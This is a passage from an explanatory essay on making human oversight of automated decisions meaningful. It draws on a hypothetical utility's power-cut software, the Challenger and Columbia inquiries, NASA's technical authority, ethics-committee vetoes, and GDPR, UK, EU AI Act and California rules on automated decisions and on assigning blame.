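| Not checked | Patients sent home since the last update of the register, backup batteries, dialysis machines, refrigerated insulin |
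| Evidence from elsewhere | The health service's register, with its date, and the warehouse manager's answer by phone |

Replacing the 30 homes shifts only 45 kilowatts, less than 1 per cent of the cut. The duty manager could hardly have thought of doing this when the register was in a desk drawer and the screen showed only one plan.

While the software is still searching, the manager answers the question "Who must not lose power tonight?" Typing the answer takes half a minute, and it stays at the top of the screen when the plans appear. The engineer on shift then confirms whether the network would hold under each plan, and the manager decides which homes, if any, should lose power. There is no button for approving everything at once. "Refuse this plan" sends the software back to look for another, and "refuse any plan that does this" rules out an effect, such as cutting off anyone on the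 register, for the rest of the evening.

If the manager hasn't answered after five minutes, the request goes to a named deputy. If nobody has answered after 15 minutes, the software carries out a fallback that the utility chose publicly in advance, which spares registered homes and rotates short power cuts from street to street. Doing nothing by default would put the 60,000 homes at risk. The original plan should never be the default, because it would disconnect the ventilators if nobody answered. On quiet evenings the utility can run drills with invented plans, some of which would cut off a registered home, and count how many of those the managers stop.

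The register will still not include a patient who came home yesterday, after its last update. The screen should give the phone number of the hospital ward that discharges these patients next to "patients sent home since the last update".

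## Keeping ethical review independent inside an organisation

Even with that screen, the utility could end up with managers who approve everything. If the director of operations sets the duty managers' pay and can remove any question that slows them down, the people who want plans carried out also control the people who might refuse them. Formally separating the people who propose plans from those who approve them doesn't prevent this. NASA had separate reviewers before it lost the space shuttles Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003.

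### The night before Challenger's launch

On 27 January 1986, NASA called off that day's launch of Challenger because of high winds. Officials then asked everyone concerned whether a launch within 24 hours was feasible, and nobody named a problem with the boosters. That afternoon, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's solid rocket motors, heard that the temperature at the launch site might fall to 18°F (−8°C) overnight. They worried that the cold would harden the O-rings, the rubber seals that keep hot gas from escaping through the joints in each booster. One of them, Roger Boisjoly, compared sealing a joint with hardened rubber to pushing a brick into a crack instead of a sponge.

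The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident used testimony to reconstruct the conference call held the evening before the launch. Thiokol's vice president of engineering, Robert Lund, recommended against launching with the O-rings below 53°F (12°C), the coldest they had been on any earlier flight. Lawrence Mulloy, NASA's booster manager, disagreed, with some reason. NASA had no temperature limit for the joints, and the shuttle had flown 24 times without one. Gas had leaked past a seal on a flight at 75°F, and O-rings had worked in two tests at 30°F. A new limit of 53°F might delay the launch until April.

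Thiokol's managers asked for a five-minute break from the call but took about 30 minutes. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, argued against launching until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, a senior vice president, then asked Lund to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat". Four managers decided among themselves, and Thiokol returned to the call and recommended launching. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off the next morning, killing all seven people aboard.

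Flight reviews had always required Thiokol to show that its motors were ready. That night, Lund testified, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready", and the engineers couldn't. To see why this mattered so much, let $q$ be the highest chance of disaster that NASA would accept, and let the evidence be compatible with any chance from $L$ to $U$. The two burdens of proof give two rules:

$$\text{prove it safe: launch only if } U \le q; \qquad \text{prove it unsafe: launch unless } L > q.$$

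The rules usually agree when the data are good, but with poor data $q$ lies between $L$ and $U$, so the first rule stops the launch and the second allows it. If every flight carried the same risk, 24 flights without a disaster would be compatible with any chance from zero to about 12 per cent (at 95 per cent confidence). That record couldn't show whether the risk was above or below 1 in 100. It was even less informative about a cold morning, because none of the 24 had launched in such cold.

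The officials with the power to stop the launch never heard about the argument. Mulloy's superior, Stanley Reinartz, decided not to report it to the next level. Mulloy phoned the shuttle programme's manager at about 11.30 pm to discuss the ships that would recover the boosters, but didn't mention the O-rings. He had also waived an earlier launch constraint on the seals six times in a row without the most senior officials knowing. The launch director, Gene Thomas, testified that he would not have launched if he had known about the 53°F limit.

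A few hours before lift-off, a crew checking the pad for ice measured about 8°F near the bottom of the right-hand booster. They didn't report it because no launch rule mentioned surface temperature. Like the utility's software, they were checking against a list that left out an important condition.

### What investigators found after Columbia

The Challenger commission recommended an independent safety office with direct authority across NASA. NASA created an office within months, but its head didn't get that authority, and most of the money for safety staff at NASA's field centres still came from the activities they were supposed to check. The US General Accounting Office objected to this in 1990.

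In January 2003, insulating foam struck Columbia's wing during launch. The shuttle broke up on its return to Earth two weeks later, killing its crew of seven. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) found that shuttle managers were still "buying" safety services from experts whose jobs depended on the purchase. One official at the Johnson Space Center represented the centre, the shuttle programme and headquarters on safety, so he had to give an independent assessment of his own work. Without their own analysts, the safety staff could only approve the programme's conclusions unchecked or argue in a meeting against people who nearly always had more information.

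While Columbia was in orbit, engineers asked for pictures of the damaged area. Managers refused, which left the engineers to prove that the shuttle was in danger without the pictures that might have shown it. The board called this an inversion of the burden of proof, the same reversal that Lund had described 17 years earlier. The engineers' findings also shrank as they moved up the hierarchy. A 40-minute briefing became a three-minute item at the managers' meeting. One slide mentioned only near the bottom that the foam was an estimated 640 times larger than the samples behind the damage model. (Later analysis put it at 400 times.)

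NASA had told the board that any employee could stop an operation at the first sign of trouble, but the safety staff at the relevant meetings were mostly silent.

The board recommended a technical authority that would own the engineering requirements and be the only body allowed to waive them. It would decide what counted as an anomaly and verify for itself that a shuttle was ready to launch. Headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," said board member Stephen Turcotte, quoted in Warwick's coverage of the findings.

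Part of the board's evidence came from organisations that already worked this way. The US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme, which keeps technical authority separate from programme management, had operated for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. The Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit body that independently verifies US Air Force launches, reported a 2.9 per cent failure rate for expendable rockets, compared with 14.6 per cent in the commercial sector. The two sectors flew different rockets with different budgets, so independent review can't account for the whole gap.

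### Who has to agree before NASA takes a risk

NASA's first version of the technical authority relied on individual experts. Government Executive's *Risky Business* (2005) reported that by May 2005 the authority's head, Rex Geveden, had given warrants to 44 specialists in fields such as thermal analysis. They could make technical decisions about safety without his consent, and NASA paid them from separate accounts so that a project's costs and deadlines wouldn't sway them.

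NASA's later system has three technical authorities: engineering, safety and mission assurance, and health and medical. The agency's *Technical Authority FAQs* explain that their authority comes from the NASA Administrator through a separate line from the project managers'. If a technical authority and a project manager disagree, the dispute goes to the next level up in both lines.

Under NASA's *Agency Risk Management Procedural Requirements* (2022), one named manager, not a committee, is accountable for accepting a risk. Before the manager accepts a risk to safety, the relevant technical authority has to concur on three points:

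1. The technical case is sound.
2. The decision is within the manager's authority.
3. The risk is acceptable.

Because the questions are separate, a physician on the health and medical side could agree that a calculation of radiation exposure was correct and still refuse to agree that the crew should receive the dose. The rules also treat cancelling a promised safety test as a decision to accept risk, so a late project can't quietly drop the test.

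When a technical authority doesn't concur, the decision goes to the next level of management. This is weaker than a veto, because a more senior manager can still accept the risk. But that manager has to do so knowingly, whereas the senior officials who approved Challenger's launch didn't know that engineers had objected to it.

#### Consent from the people at risk

If people could be hurt, NASA also requires formal consent from an official spokesperson for those taking the risk, such as astronauts or pilots, and from their supervisors. General Donald Kutyna, a member of the Challenger commission, had argued for something similar to Mulloy. Kutyna said that if he had just argued with Boeing for two hours about whether an airliner's wing would fall off, he would at least mention it to the pilot.

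A spokesperson can refuse consent when an individual astronaut might give it for fear of losing a place on the crew. But consent on someone's behalf is still a substitute for asking them, and supervisors may have their own reasons for wanting a mission to go ahead. The arrangement is weakest for the general public, including people living under a rocket's path, because the NASA Administrator consents for them and also heads the agency that wants to launch the rocket.

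Independence also has to be maintained. In 2003, the Columbia board asked for separate funding for technical authority. Fifteen years later, in a decision memo, NASA (2018) approved a plan to identify the minimum core of independently funded technical authority and find the gaps in it.

### A refusal that officials can't reverse

Research ethics committees in the United States, called institutional review boards or IRBs, have a power that NASA's technical authorities lack. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Review by Institution* (45 CFR 46.112), officials of a university or hospital may reject a study that the committee has approved, but they may not approve one that it hasn't. The same wording appears in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Review by institution* for research under the Food and Drug Administration, and in the Social Security Administration's *Review by Institution*.

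Let $C = 1$ if the committee approves a study and $O = 1$ if the officials do, with 0 for a refusal. The study may go ahead only if

$$C \times O = 1.$$

If the officials could overrule the committee in both directions, the result would simply be $O$, and the committee would be an adviser.

Suppose a hospital stands to receive a $3 million grant for a drug trial. Its laboratory is ready, enough patients are available and the research director is keen, so the trial passes all the hospital's usual feasibility checks. The ethics committee refuses approval because the consent form hides a serious side effect. The director can't change the committee's decision by offering more money, better equipment or a faster timetable. The researchers have to fix the consent form and apply again. The director can still cancel a trial that the committee approves, for example because the hospital can't afford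 it, since cancelling exposes no patient to the trial's risks.

Under guidance from HHS, the US health department, an institution must certify to the agency funding non-exempt research, before the research begins, that a committee has reviewed and approved it. No one can therefore use the grant to argue that the work is already under way.

The veto is designed to make wrongful approval less likely, even though it makes wrongful refusal more likely. That suits research, because a wrongful approval can injure someone who had nothing to gain from the study, while researchers can usually revise a refused proposal. The veto would not suit the utility on the evening of the transformer failure, because refusing every plan could black out 60,000 homes. But the utility could use such a veto months earlier, when it writes the rules for choosing which homes to disconnect.

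This protection covers only research. A hospital might need a committee's approval to study whether a program like nH Predict sends patients home too early. An insurer probably wouldn't need approval to use the same program in its ordinary business, even if that affected far more patients.

### Building a reviewer into the utility

Suppose the utility appoints a reviewer to approve its disconnection rules. The table lists the safeguards the reviewer would need and what each would prevent.

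| Safeguard | What it prevents | At the utility |
|---|---|---|
| Separate reporting line and budget | Managers punishing a refusal or starving the review | The reviewer answers to the board of directors, which also sets the budget |
| Access to information | Judging a plan from its author's summary | The reviewer can open the network model and the ventilator register without asking |
| Power to stop | Advice that managers can ignore | No disconnection rule takes effect without the reviewer's approval |
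| Protected dissent | An objection getting no further than the objector's boss | Any engineer can send an objection to the board, and managers may not penalise them for it |
| Written reasons | A disagreement vanishing from the record | Each approval states the main objection and the answer to it |
| A named person who accepts the remaining risk | Everyone relying on someone else's agreement | The chief executive signs for the harm the rule may still cause |
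| A route of appeal | A mistaken refusal standing for good, or private pressure to change it | Managers can ask a second, equally independent reviewer to hear the case |

Written reasons can easily be one-sided. At 5 am on the day of the Challenger launch, William Lucas, who ran the NASA centre responsible for the boosters, saw a document signed by a Thiokol manager that recommended launching and gave only the reasons in favour. Lucas testified that he would have objected if he had known that nearly all of Thiokol's engineers opposed the flight.

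That signature also shows why somebody has to be responsible for the risk. Lucas relied on Thiokol's recommendation and the agreement of NASA's engineers. One of those engineers, George Hardy, had said he would not recommend launching over Thiokol's objections. Thiokol then withdrew its objections under pressure from NASA, and the commission concluded that the company had done so "to accommodate a major customer".

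Protected dissent has to do more than give people a chance to speak. Near the end of the conference call, Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed with the new recommendation. Nobody answered, although Boisjoly had argued against the launch less than an hour earlier. NASA's *Dissenting Opinion FAQs* describe a formal process in which a person asks for a disagreement to be recorded and higher management has to decide it. The Navy's reactor programme goes further by making its managers responsible for critically examining the proposal themselves if nobody offers a minority opinion.

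### Objections from people who have to get things done

Review sometimes takes too long, and the delay can harm people who need the result, such as patients waiting for a treatment. But the length of the delay is often part of the dispute. On the first call about the Challenger launch, Thiokol thought NASA should wait until noon or the afternoon. By late evening the participants were discussing a temperature limit that might have delayed launches until April. A reviewer could have postponed that one launch while engineers worked out whether the shuttle needed a permanent limit. Deadlines for reviewers also help, provided that a missed deadline sends the case to another reviewer and doesn't count as approval.

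A second complaint is that reviewers don't understand the work. This was true of Columbia's safety staff, who couldn't run detailed analyses of their own. The board recommended giving them engineers and money. An earlier edition of NASA's safety policy accordingly required the technical authority to base its agreement on an independent assessment of the risk. The utility's reviewer would need an engineer to check the line loads and someone who knows how a power cut affects a household with a ventilator.

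Review can turn into paperwork, as it did at NASA. The documents certifying Challenger as ready to fly were several inches thick, and none of them mentioned the O-ring problem. By 2003 the shuttle programme listed 4,222 items whose failure would destroy the shuttle and kill the crew, and it had granted waivers for 3,233 of them, or 77 per cent. More than a third of those waivers had gone ten years without review. If the waivers had carried expiry dates, someone would have had to justify each one again.

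Refusal rates are a poor way to judge reviewers because, as Aghion and Tirole warned, people hold back proposals they expect a superior to reject. In a training presentation, *Dissenting Opinion Process*, NASA claims numerous cases in which dissent led to changes that improved safety. NASA is reporting its own successes, but changes are the right thing to count. The utility could usefully count the disconnection rules that the reviewer altered, those that managers withdrew, and the harmful ones that got through anyway.

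The most serious objection is that reviewers lose their independence when they become inconvenient to the organisation. NASA's management can accept a risk even when a technical authority disagrees. University officials can't overrule their ethics committee in this way, but they may be able to appoint more compliant members or leave it short of staff. US Central Command shrank its civilian-harm team before the Minab strike, though it did not abolish it.

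The FedScoop opinion article *Just having a 'human in the loop' is not AI governance* argues that government agencies using AI need designated officials who can suspend a system and must accept responsibility when it fails. Designating an official would achieve little if the official's department could remove the staff who investigate the system. The utility could make removing them harder by requiring its board to vote in public on any cut to the reviewer's budget, after the reviewer has listed the checks the cut would end.

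## Legal duties and responsibility after the action

The utility's board could abolish the post of independent reviewer a year after creating it, but it can't remove a legal duty. Several laws now restrict what organisations may do to people on the basis of an automated output, and most of these laws rely on human involvement. An organisation can satisfy parts of them by having a person present, even if that person doesn't make the decision.

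### When a score is already a decision

Article 22 of the GDPR, the European Union's main data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to certain decisions "based solely on automated processing". The right covers decisions that have legal effects, such as refusing a benefit, or that affect someone to a similar degree. It does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it and includes safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

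The word "solely" leaves a loophole. A bank could have an employee click "refuse" whenever a credit score is low and then claim that a person made the decision. The agency that calculated the score could claim that it only supplied information.

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered whether a credit score was itself an automated decision. A lender had refused a loan to a woman, identified as OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. She asked SCHUFA to show her the data it held on her and to erase some of it. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets and said its customers made the actual decisions. The data protection commissioner for Hesse declined to intervene, so OQ went to court in Wiesbaden, and that court referred the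 question to the CJEU.

The CJEU ruled on 7 December 2023 that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The Wiesbaden court had found that banks almost always refused consumers with low scores. The CJEU also pointed out that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the duty to explain the score under the rules on automated decisions would fall on the bank, which generally lacks the information, rather than on SCHUFA, which has it. Calculating such a score is therefore prohibited unless one of the exceptions applies, even if nobody complains.

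The ruling makes it harder to pass off an automated decision as a human one because an employee clicked a button. By the same reasoning, a discharge date from nH Predict could be a decision if an insurer almost always followed it, although the GDPR doesn't govern American insurers. DataGuidance's *Hamburg* reported that Hamburg's data protection commissioner compared credit agencies with AI systems on the day of the ruling, because AI systems also often do the preparatory work for someone else's decision.

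The CJEU didn't define "strongly". Suppose one bank refuses 98 of every 100 applicants with low scores and another refuses 60. The ruling fits the first bank well, but its 98 refusals don't prove that its staff used no judgment, since a careful lender might have refused the same people. A better test is how the bank treats applicants whose other evidence contradicts the score. If ten of them can show that an unpaid debt belonged to someone else, and the bank still refuses nine, its staff are only passing on SCHUFA's result.

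Article 22 also puts the agency in an odd position, because the same calculation can be lawful or unlawful depending on what its customers do with it. The article mainly attaches conditions to decisions made without a person, and it sets no standard for how well a person must decide.

### The British test

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU and has since rewritten its rules on automated decisions. Under Article 22A in the UK version of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision relies on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone. The change took effect on 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes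 it as a move from a general prohibition to a more permissive system based on safeguards. Organisations may now automate most decisions that significantly affect people if they inform those people, let them make representations, and let them obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces the law, published draft guidance on 31 March 2026. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) (ADM is automated decision-making) expects the person involved to:

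- review the decision at a point where the review can affect the outcome
- be able to influence that outcome
- have the discretion and authority to change it
- have enough training to understand the system's logic and limits
- take account of the relevant data.

The person has to do this for every decision, so spot checks aren't enough. Designing the system doesn't count either, because the designers finish their work long before the system assesses anyone. But the draft does allow a simple standing rule. If a shop decides in advance which payment cards to accept, the till only applies that decision when it rejects one.

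The ICO also engaged with more than 30 employers about recruitment, according to A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations*. Most believed their software only supported decisions, since hiring managers had to look at the scores and select candidates themselves. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports evidence that managers were often making solely automated decisions without realising it. In its case study, software marks candidates red, amber or green. The manager has been trained to review every application, but reads the green ones and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red rejections as solely automated, even though the manager clicked the button for each.

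A single round of hiring can therefore include both kinds of decision. If 250 of 400 applicants are red, reading each application for three minutes would take twelve and a half hours, while glancing at each for five seconds would take about 21 minutes. The employer presumably bought the software to save that time. The ICO requires employers either to spend the twelve and a half hours or to apply the safeguards for automated decisions.

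Among the civilian rules discussed here, this test comes close to requiring an actual decision, because it concerns what the person did with each case. But once a manager's involvement counts as meaningful, the candidate loses the Article 22C right to contest the result, so an employer has a reason to judge its own reviews generously. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report on public services written with the law firm Shoosmiths, notes that other laws often still require human review and transparency. Ministers can also make regulations, with Parliament's approval, that declare particular arrangements meaningful or not, which could close loopholes or create one.

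### Article 14 of the EU AI Act, clause by clause

The EU's AI Act sets extra requirements for systems it classes as high-risk, including many used in hiring, lending and policing. Article 14 requires providers, the companies that develop these systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Oversight must aim to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and must match the system's risks, autonomy and setting. The provider can build oversight measures into the product or specify measures for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to carry out.

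Paragraph 4 lists what the provider must enable an overseer to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. The last column of this table describes a hypothetical duty manager at a utility whose software falls under the Act.

| Clause | What the overseer must be able to do | How she could still end up deciding nothing |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for faults | She knows that the model lacks medical data but has no other source for it |
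| (b) | Remain aware of the risk of automation bias | She has passed a course on it and approves plans as quickly as before |
| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | She knows that "unoccupied" means a score of 0.9 but can't check any of the homes |
| (d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | She has a refuse button, and her director questions every use of it |
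| (e) | Intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state | She can stop it but hears about the harm afterwards |

The weakness is in the word *enabled*, much as it was with *allow* in the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, because a person can have all five abilities and use none of them. A separate article requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, which helps with the last two rows. McClune (2026), in *AI's human in the loop means you*, complains that nobody says who this person is or how to enforce the requirement. She cites a 404 Media report that several contractors OpenAI relied on to grade its model's answers lost their jobs for having AI do the grading. Anyone inspecting the arrangement only on paper would have concluded that people were doing the grading.

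*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) identifies effective oversight as a requirement that is hard to check with traditional compliance tests. An inspector can test a stop button by pressing it, but finding out whether overseers notice bad recommendations takes something like the seeded test cases described earlier, which Article 14 doesn't require.

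Paragraph 5 is stricter. It applies to remote biometric identification, such as comparing faces in a crowd with a watch list. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the deployer may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it. The deployer therefore needs their confirmation, and it isn't enough that they could have objected but didn't. Both people could still be fooled by the same resemblance if they only compare the same two photographs.

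The two-person check doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. Yet a second person's check matters most in these settings, because a wrong match can lead to an arrest or a deportation. The police could object to the workload. If cameras scan 100,000 faces and wrongly match one in 1,000, officers get 100 false matches, and two five-minute checks of each would take nearly 17 hours.

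The duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those in Article 14, now apply from 2 December 2027. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that an amending regulation postponed them from 2 August 2026, less than a week before that date.

### Firing people in California

On 30 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", which takes effect on 1 July 2027. The bill's text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), prohibits employers from relying solely on an automated decision system to discipline or fire someone. If an employer relies *primarily* on such a system, it must direct a person to corroborate the decision. If that person can't corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer must not use it for the decision.

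This is stronger than giving a reviewer permission to object. If she finds no evidence either way, the employer can't use the output, so the burden of proof is on whoever wants to fire the employee. Morton Thiokol's engineers had the opposite burden the night before Challenger's launch, when they had to show that launching was unsafe.

The standard of corroboration is less impressive, because the reviewer may use personnel files, witness interviews or samples of the employee's work, but the law also allows the data that the system itself used. Suppose a warehouse's software recommends firing a packer because her scanner recorded 40 items an hour against a target of 90. A reviewer who opens the scanner log will find 40 items an hour and can call the recommendation corroborated. If the scanner was broken, only a conversation with the packer or her supervisor would reveal it. The reviews at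 Minab seem to have failed in this way.

Much will also depend on what "primarily" means. National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* predicts litigation and notes that the statute doesn't define the word. An employer who wants to avoid corroboration can say the score was one of several factors. The law partly addresses this. Once someone shows that an employer used a system for a "disciplinary or deactivation decision", the employer must prove that it didn't primarily rely on the system or that it followed the rules. "Deactivation", the usual word for removing a gig worker from an app, seems to be left over from an earlier draft. CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) shows legislators deleting it elsewhere in favour of "disciplinary or termination". A court may therefore have to decide whether the shifted burden of proof covers an ordinary firing.

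An employer that relied primarily on an automated system to fire someone must tell the employee so in a written notice, which must also say that a person corroborated the system's output. The notice must give a human contact but need not name the reviewer or describe what they checked. Employees can ask for a description of their own data. An earlier draft would have given them a copy of the last 12 months of that data and let them sue for damages. The final version leaves enforcement to the Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors.

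The penalty is $500 per violation. If a reviewer costs $50 an hour and a careful check takes two hours, the check costs $100. An employer that expected the authorities to catch one violation in ten would face an average penalty of $50 for each check it skipped. Possible punitive damages and legal fees make skipping checks riskier, but the fixed penalty alone probably isn't enough to make many careful checks worth their cost to the employer.

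The law is also narrow. According to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*, the bill that Newsom vetoed in 2025 would have covered hiring, promotions and independent contractors. The new definition excludes calculators and databases, so it might not cover an employer's use of arithmetic as simple as Robodebt's division by 26.

### Is anyone to blame?

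All these rules are meant to put a person near the decision before anyone is harmed, and that person is also the easiest to question afterwards. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* points out that if a system causes harm, it will matter how far its overseer followed the instructions. Philosophers have worried that nobody will be responsible for what automated systems do, and also that the wrong person will be held responsible.

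Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that people are responsible for a machine when they know enough about its behaviour to control it. Some machines learn while in use, so neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict what they will do. It would be unfair to blame either of them for an act they couldn't foresee, and the machine itself can't be blamed. Society must then either give up such machines, which Matthias thought unrealistic, or accept harms for which no one is responsible.

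The main question is what a person must foresee to be responsible. The owner of a badly trained dog can't predict which visitor it will bite, but knows that it may bite someone and can keep it on a lead. Similarly, a company that can't predict a particular output may still know that its system sometimes goes badly wrong, and can test it longer, restrict its use or not release it. Deborah Johnson (2015), in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?*, argued that whether a responsibility gap appears depends on how people arrange responsibility and isn't settled by the technology. Designers and deployers can be held to account for putting an unpredictable system to use.

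That reply removes most of the gap. The gap remains when everyone took reasonable care and the system still did something harmful that no one could have anticipated. The law can make a company pay compensation without proof of fault, but that doesn't mean the company deserves blame, and there may be nobody who does. The same thing happens when a medicine turns out to have a very rare side effect.

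Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) is about misplaced blame. It compares the operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver, but the *moral crumple zone* protects the technology and its makers at the operator's expense. One of its cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a relief valve stuck open. The operators thought it had closed because a light on the control panel went out, but this meant only that the system had sent the command to close it. Another is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots to fly manually at high altitude with unreliable readings.

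The pilots and the operators did make serious mistakes. But Elish argues that people focus on the last person to touch the controls, although others designed the panel, the training and the moment of handover. Green, in his critique of human oversight, predicts the same for officials who sign off on an algorithm's decisions.

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven tried to specify what it would take to assign blame correctly. They took the phrase "meaningful human control" from the debate on weapons and gave it two conditions. *Tracking* requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts in its environment. *Tracing* requires at least one person involved in its design or use to understand both what the system can do and that others may rightly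 hold them responsible for its effects.

Neither condition requires someone to press a button. A household circuit breaker can meet both, because it responds to the danger of fire and an engineer who understands it is responsible for the design. Having a person sit in front of an approval screen doesn't guarantee that either condition is met. The conditions are also hard to measure, and people will disagree about whose moral reasons are relevant. For example, a system that perfectly tracked a utility's wish to save money would satisfy the utility's managers but not other people.

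### One approval that went wrong

Suppose the utility had kept its old screen, with one green plan and no mention of ventilators. At 7.10 one evening a transformer fails, and the duty manager approves the disconnection of 4,000 homes after 40 seconds. A woman whose ventilator has no working battery dies. The inquiry establishes the following:

- The software firm knew that its model contained no medical data and said so deep in the manual, but its screen labelled the plan "Safe to disconnect".
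- The utility had turned down a proposal to link the ventilator register to the software, because this would have taken an engineer three weeks.
- The director of operations had told duty managers to respond within a minute and criticised slower ones at their annual reviews, though he knew that the equipment could last 20 minutes.
- The duty manager had a printed register in her desk drawer, with the woman's name on it, and didn't open it.

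| Party | What they could have done | What they are answerable for |
|---|---|---|
| Builder: the software firm | Labelled the plan "Within line limits" | A label that claimed more than the software had checked |
| Deployer: the utility | Linked the register before relying on the software | Using the software with an omission it knew about |
| Manager: the director of operations | Let the duty managers use the available time | Pressure that made a proper check unlikely |
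| Reviewer: the duty manager | Opened the drawer | Approving without looking |

The utility and its director seem most at fault, because they had time, the relevant facts and the power to choose differently. The duty manager also bears some responsibility, since she knew that some homes have ventilators and could have checked the list. But she had only a minute, her screen showed the word "safe", and she had reason to fear being slow. The warning in the firm's manual does little to excuse the firm, because its own screen contradicted the warning.

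Slightly different facts would change how the blame is divided. If the director had given her the full 20 minutes and she had spent them on her phone, she would bear much more of it. If the patient had come home the day before and was not on any register, the duty manager would bear little blame. The utility's responsibility would then depend on whether it had asked the hospital to report new patients.

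The firm's bad label doesn't halve the director's fault, because blame isn't a fixed total to be shared out. Compensation is, and employers usually pay for their employees' negligence at work, so the family would probably recover money from the utility and perhaps the firm. The disciplinary hearing could still concern only the duty manager, which would make her the moral crumple zone.

Matthias's gap doesn't arise here, because the software had learned nothing and anyone who knew its inputs could have predicted that it would ignore ventilators. Suppose instead that it had been adjusting itself to past approvals and had come to favour cutting power in districts whose residents rarely complained. Perhaps no one would have foreseen that, but someone would still have decided to let it learn from approvals and not to check where the power cuts fell.

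Tracking failed because no medical need could change the plan. Tracing also failed, though less obviously, because nobody both understood what the model left out and expected to answer for a power cut. The firm's engineers had the understanding, and the duty manager had the expectation. At least one person needed both, and the utility is also to blame for dividing them.

### What a record has to contain

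The inquiry could reach these conclusions only because someone had kept the response times, the rejected proposal and the director's instructions. If the log had contained just "Plan approved, 7.11 pm, duty manager", the inquiry would have had only the duty manager's name.

The law already pushes organisations to keep more records. The ICO's draft calls for a record of how a person was involved in a decision. The GDPR requires whoever controls the processing of personal data to be able to demonstrate compliance with its principles, a duty the CJEU repeated in the SCHUFA case. The AI Act requires logs for remote biometric identification to identify the people who verified a match. None of these duties requires a full account of a decision, which would need the following entries.

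| Entry | What it establishes | The utility's record for that evening |
|---|---|---|
| The proposal and the software version | What the system actually found | 4,000 homes, 6 megawatts, all lines within limits |
| The screen exactly as shown | What the reviewer had in front of her | One plan, labelled "Safe to disconnect" |
| Sources, their dates and known omissions | Which facts were available and which were missing | Network data from that day, no medical data |
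| Alternatives, including doing nothing | Whether there was anything to choose between | None shown |
| The decider and the source of her authority | Who was entitled to decide | Duty manager, under the rule for cuts above 1,000 homes |
| Times of opening and answering, and the real deadline | Whether she had time to examine it | Opened 7.10, answered 40 seconds later, deadline 7.30 |
| What she consulted besides the screen | Whether she had independent evidence | Nothing |
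| What a refusal would have led to | Whether she could refuse in practice | A new search, and a question from the director |
| Her reasons, and any objections from others | Whether she made an ethical judgement | "System says safe" |
| What was carried out | Whether the action matched the approval | All 4,000 homes disconnected at 7.12 |
| Who had accepted the remaining risk | Who answers for the design | Nobody |

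The power to refuse is the hardest entry to fill in honestly, because having a button to refuse a plan is little proof that a person could really do so. The record should be linked to earlier refusals and what happened to the people who made them. If duty managers refused six plans last year and the director overruled five, the managers had little power to refuse. If the record shows that nobody has ever refused a plan, an inquiry at least knows where to start asking questions.

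The system can record most entries automatically, and it should, because a reviewer who has to write a long explanation for every approval will soon paste in the same one. A person has to write the reasons, so the utility could ask for them only when a mistake might kill someone or can't be undone. Neither the duty manager nor the director should be able to edit the record afterwards. Entries also have to be made at the time of the decision, because a manager who writes the reason after a death will tend to give a better one than they had.

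A record can also make decisions worse. The response times helped the inquiry, but the director also used them to hurry people. The utility could keep the times from him and give them to the independent reviewer, who would look for approvals that came too fast.
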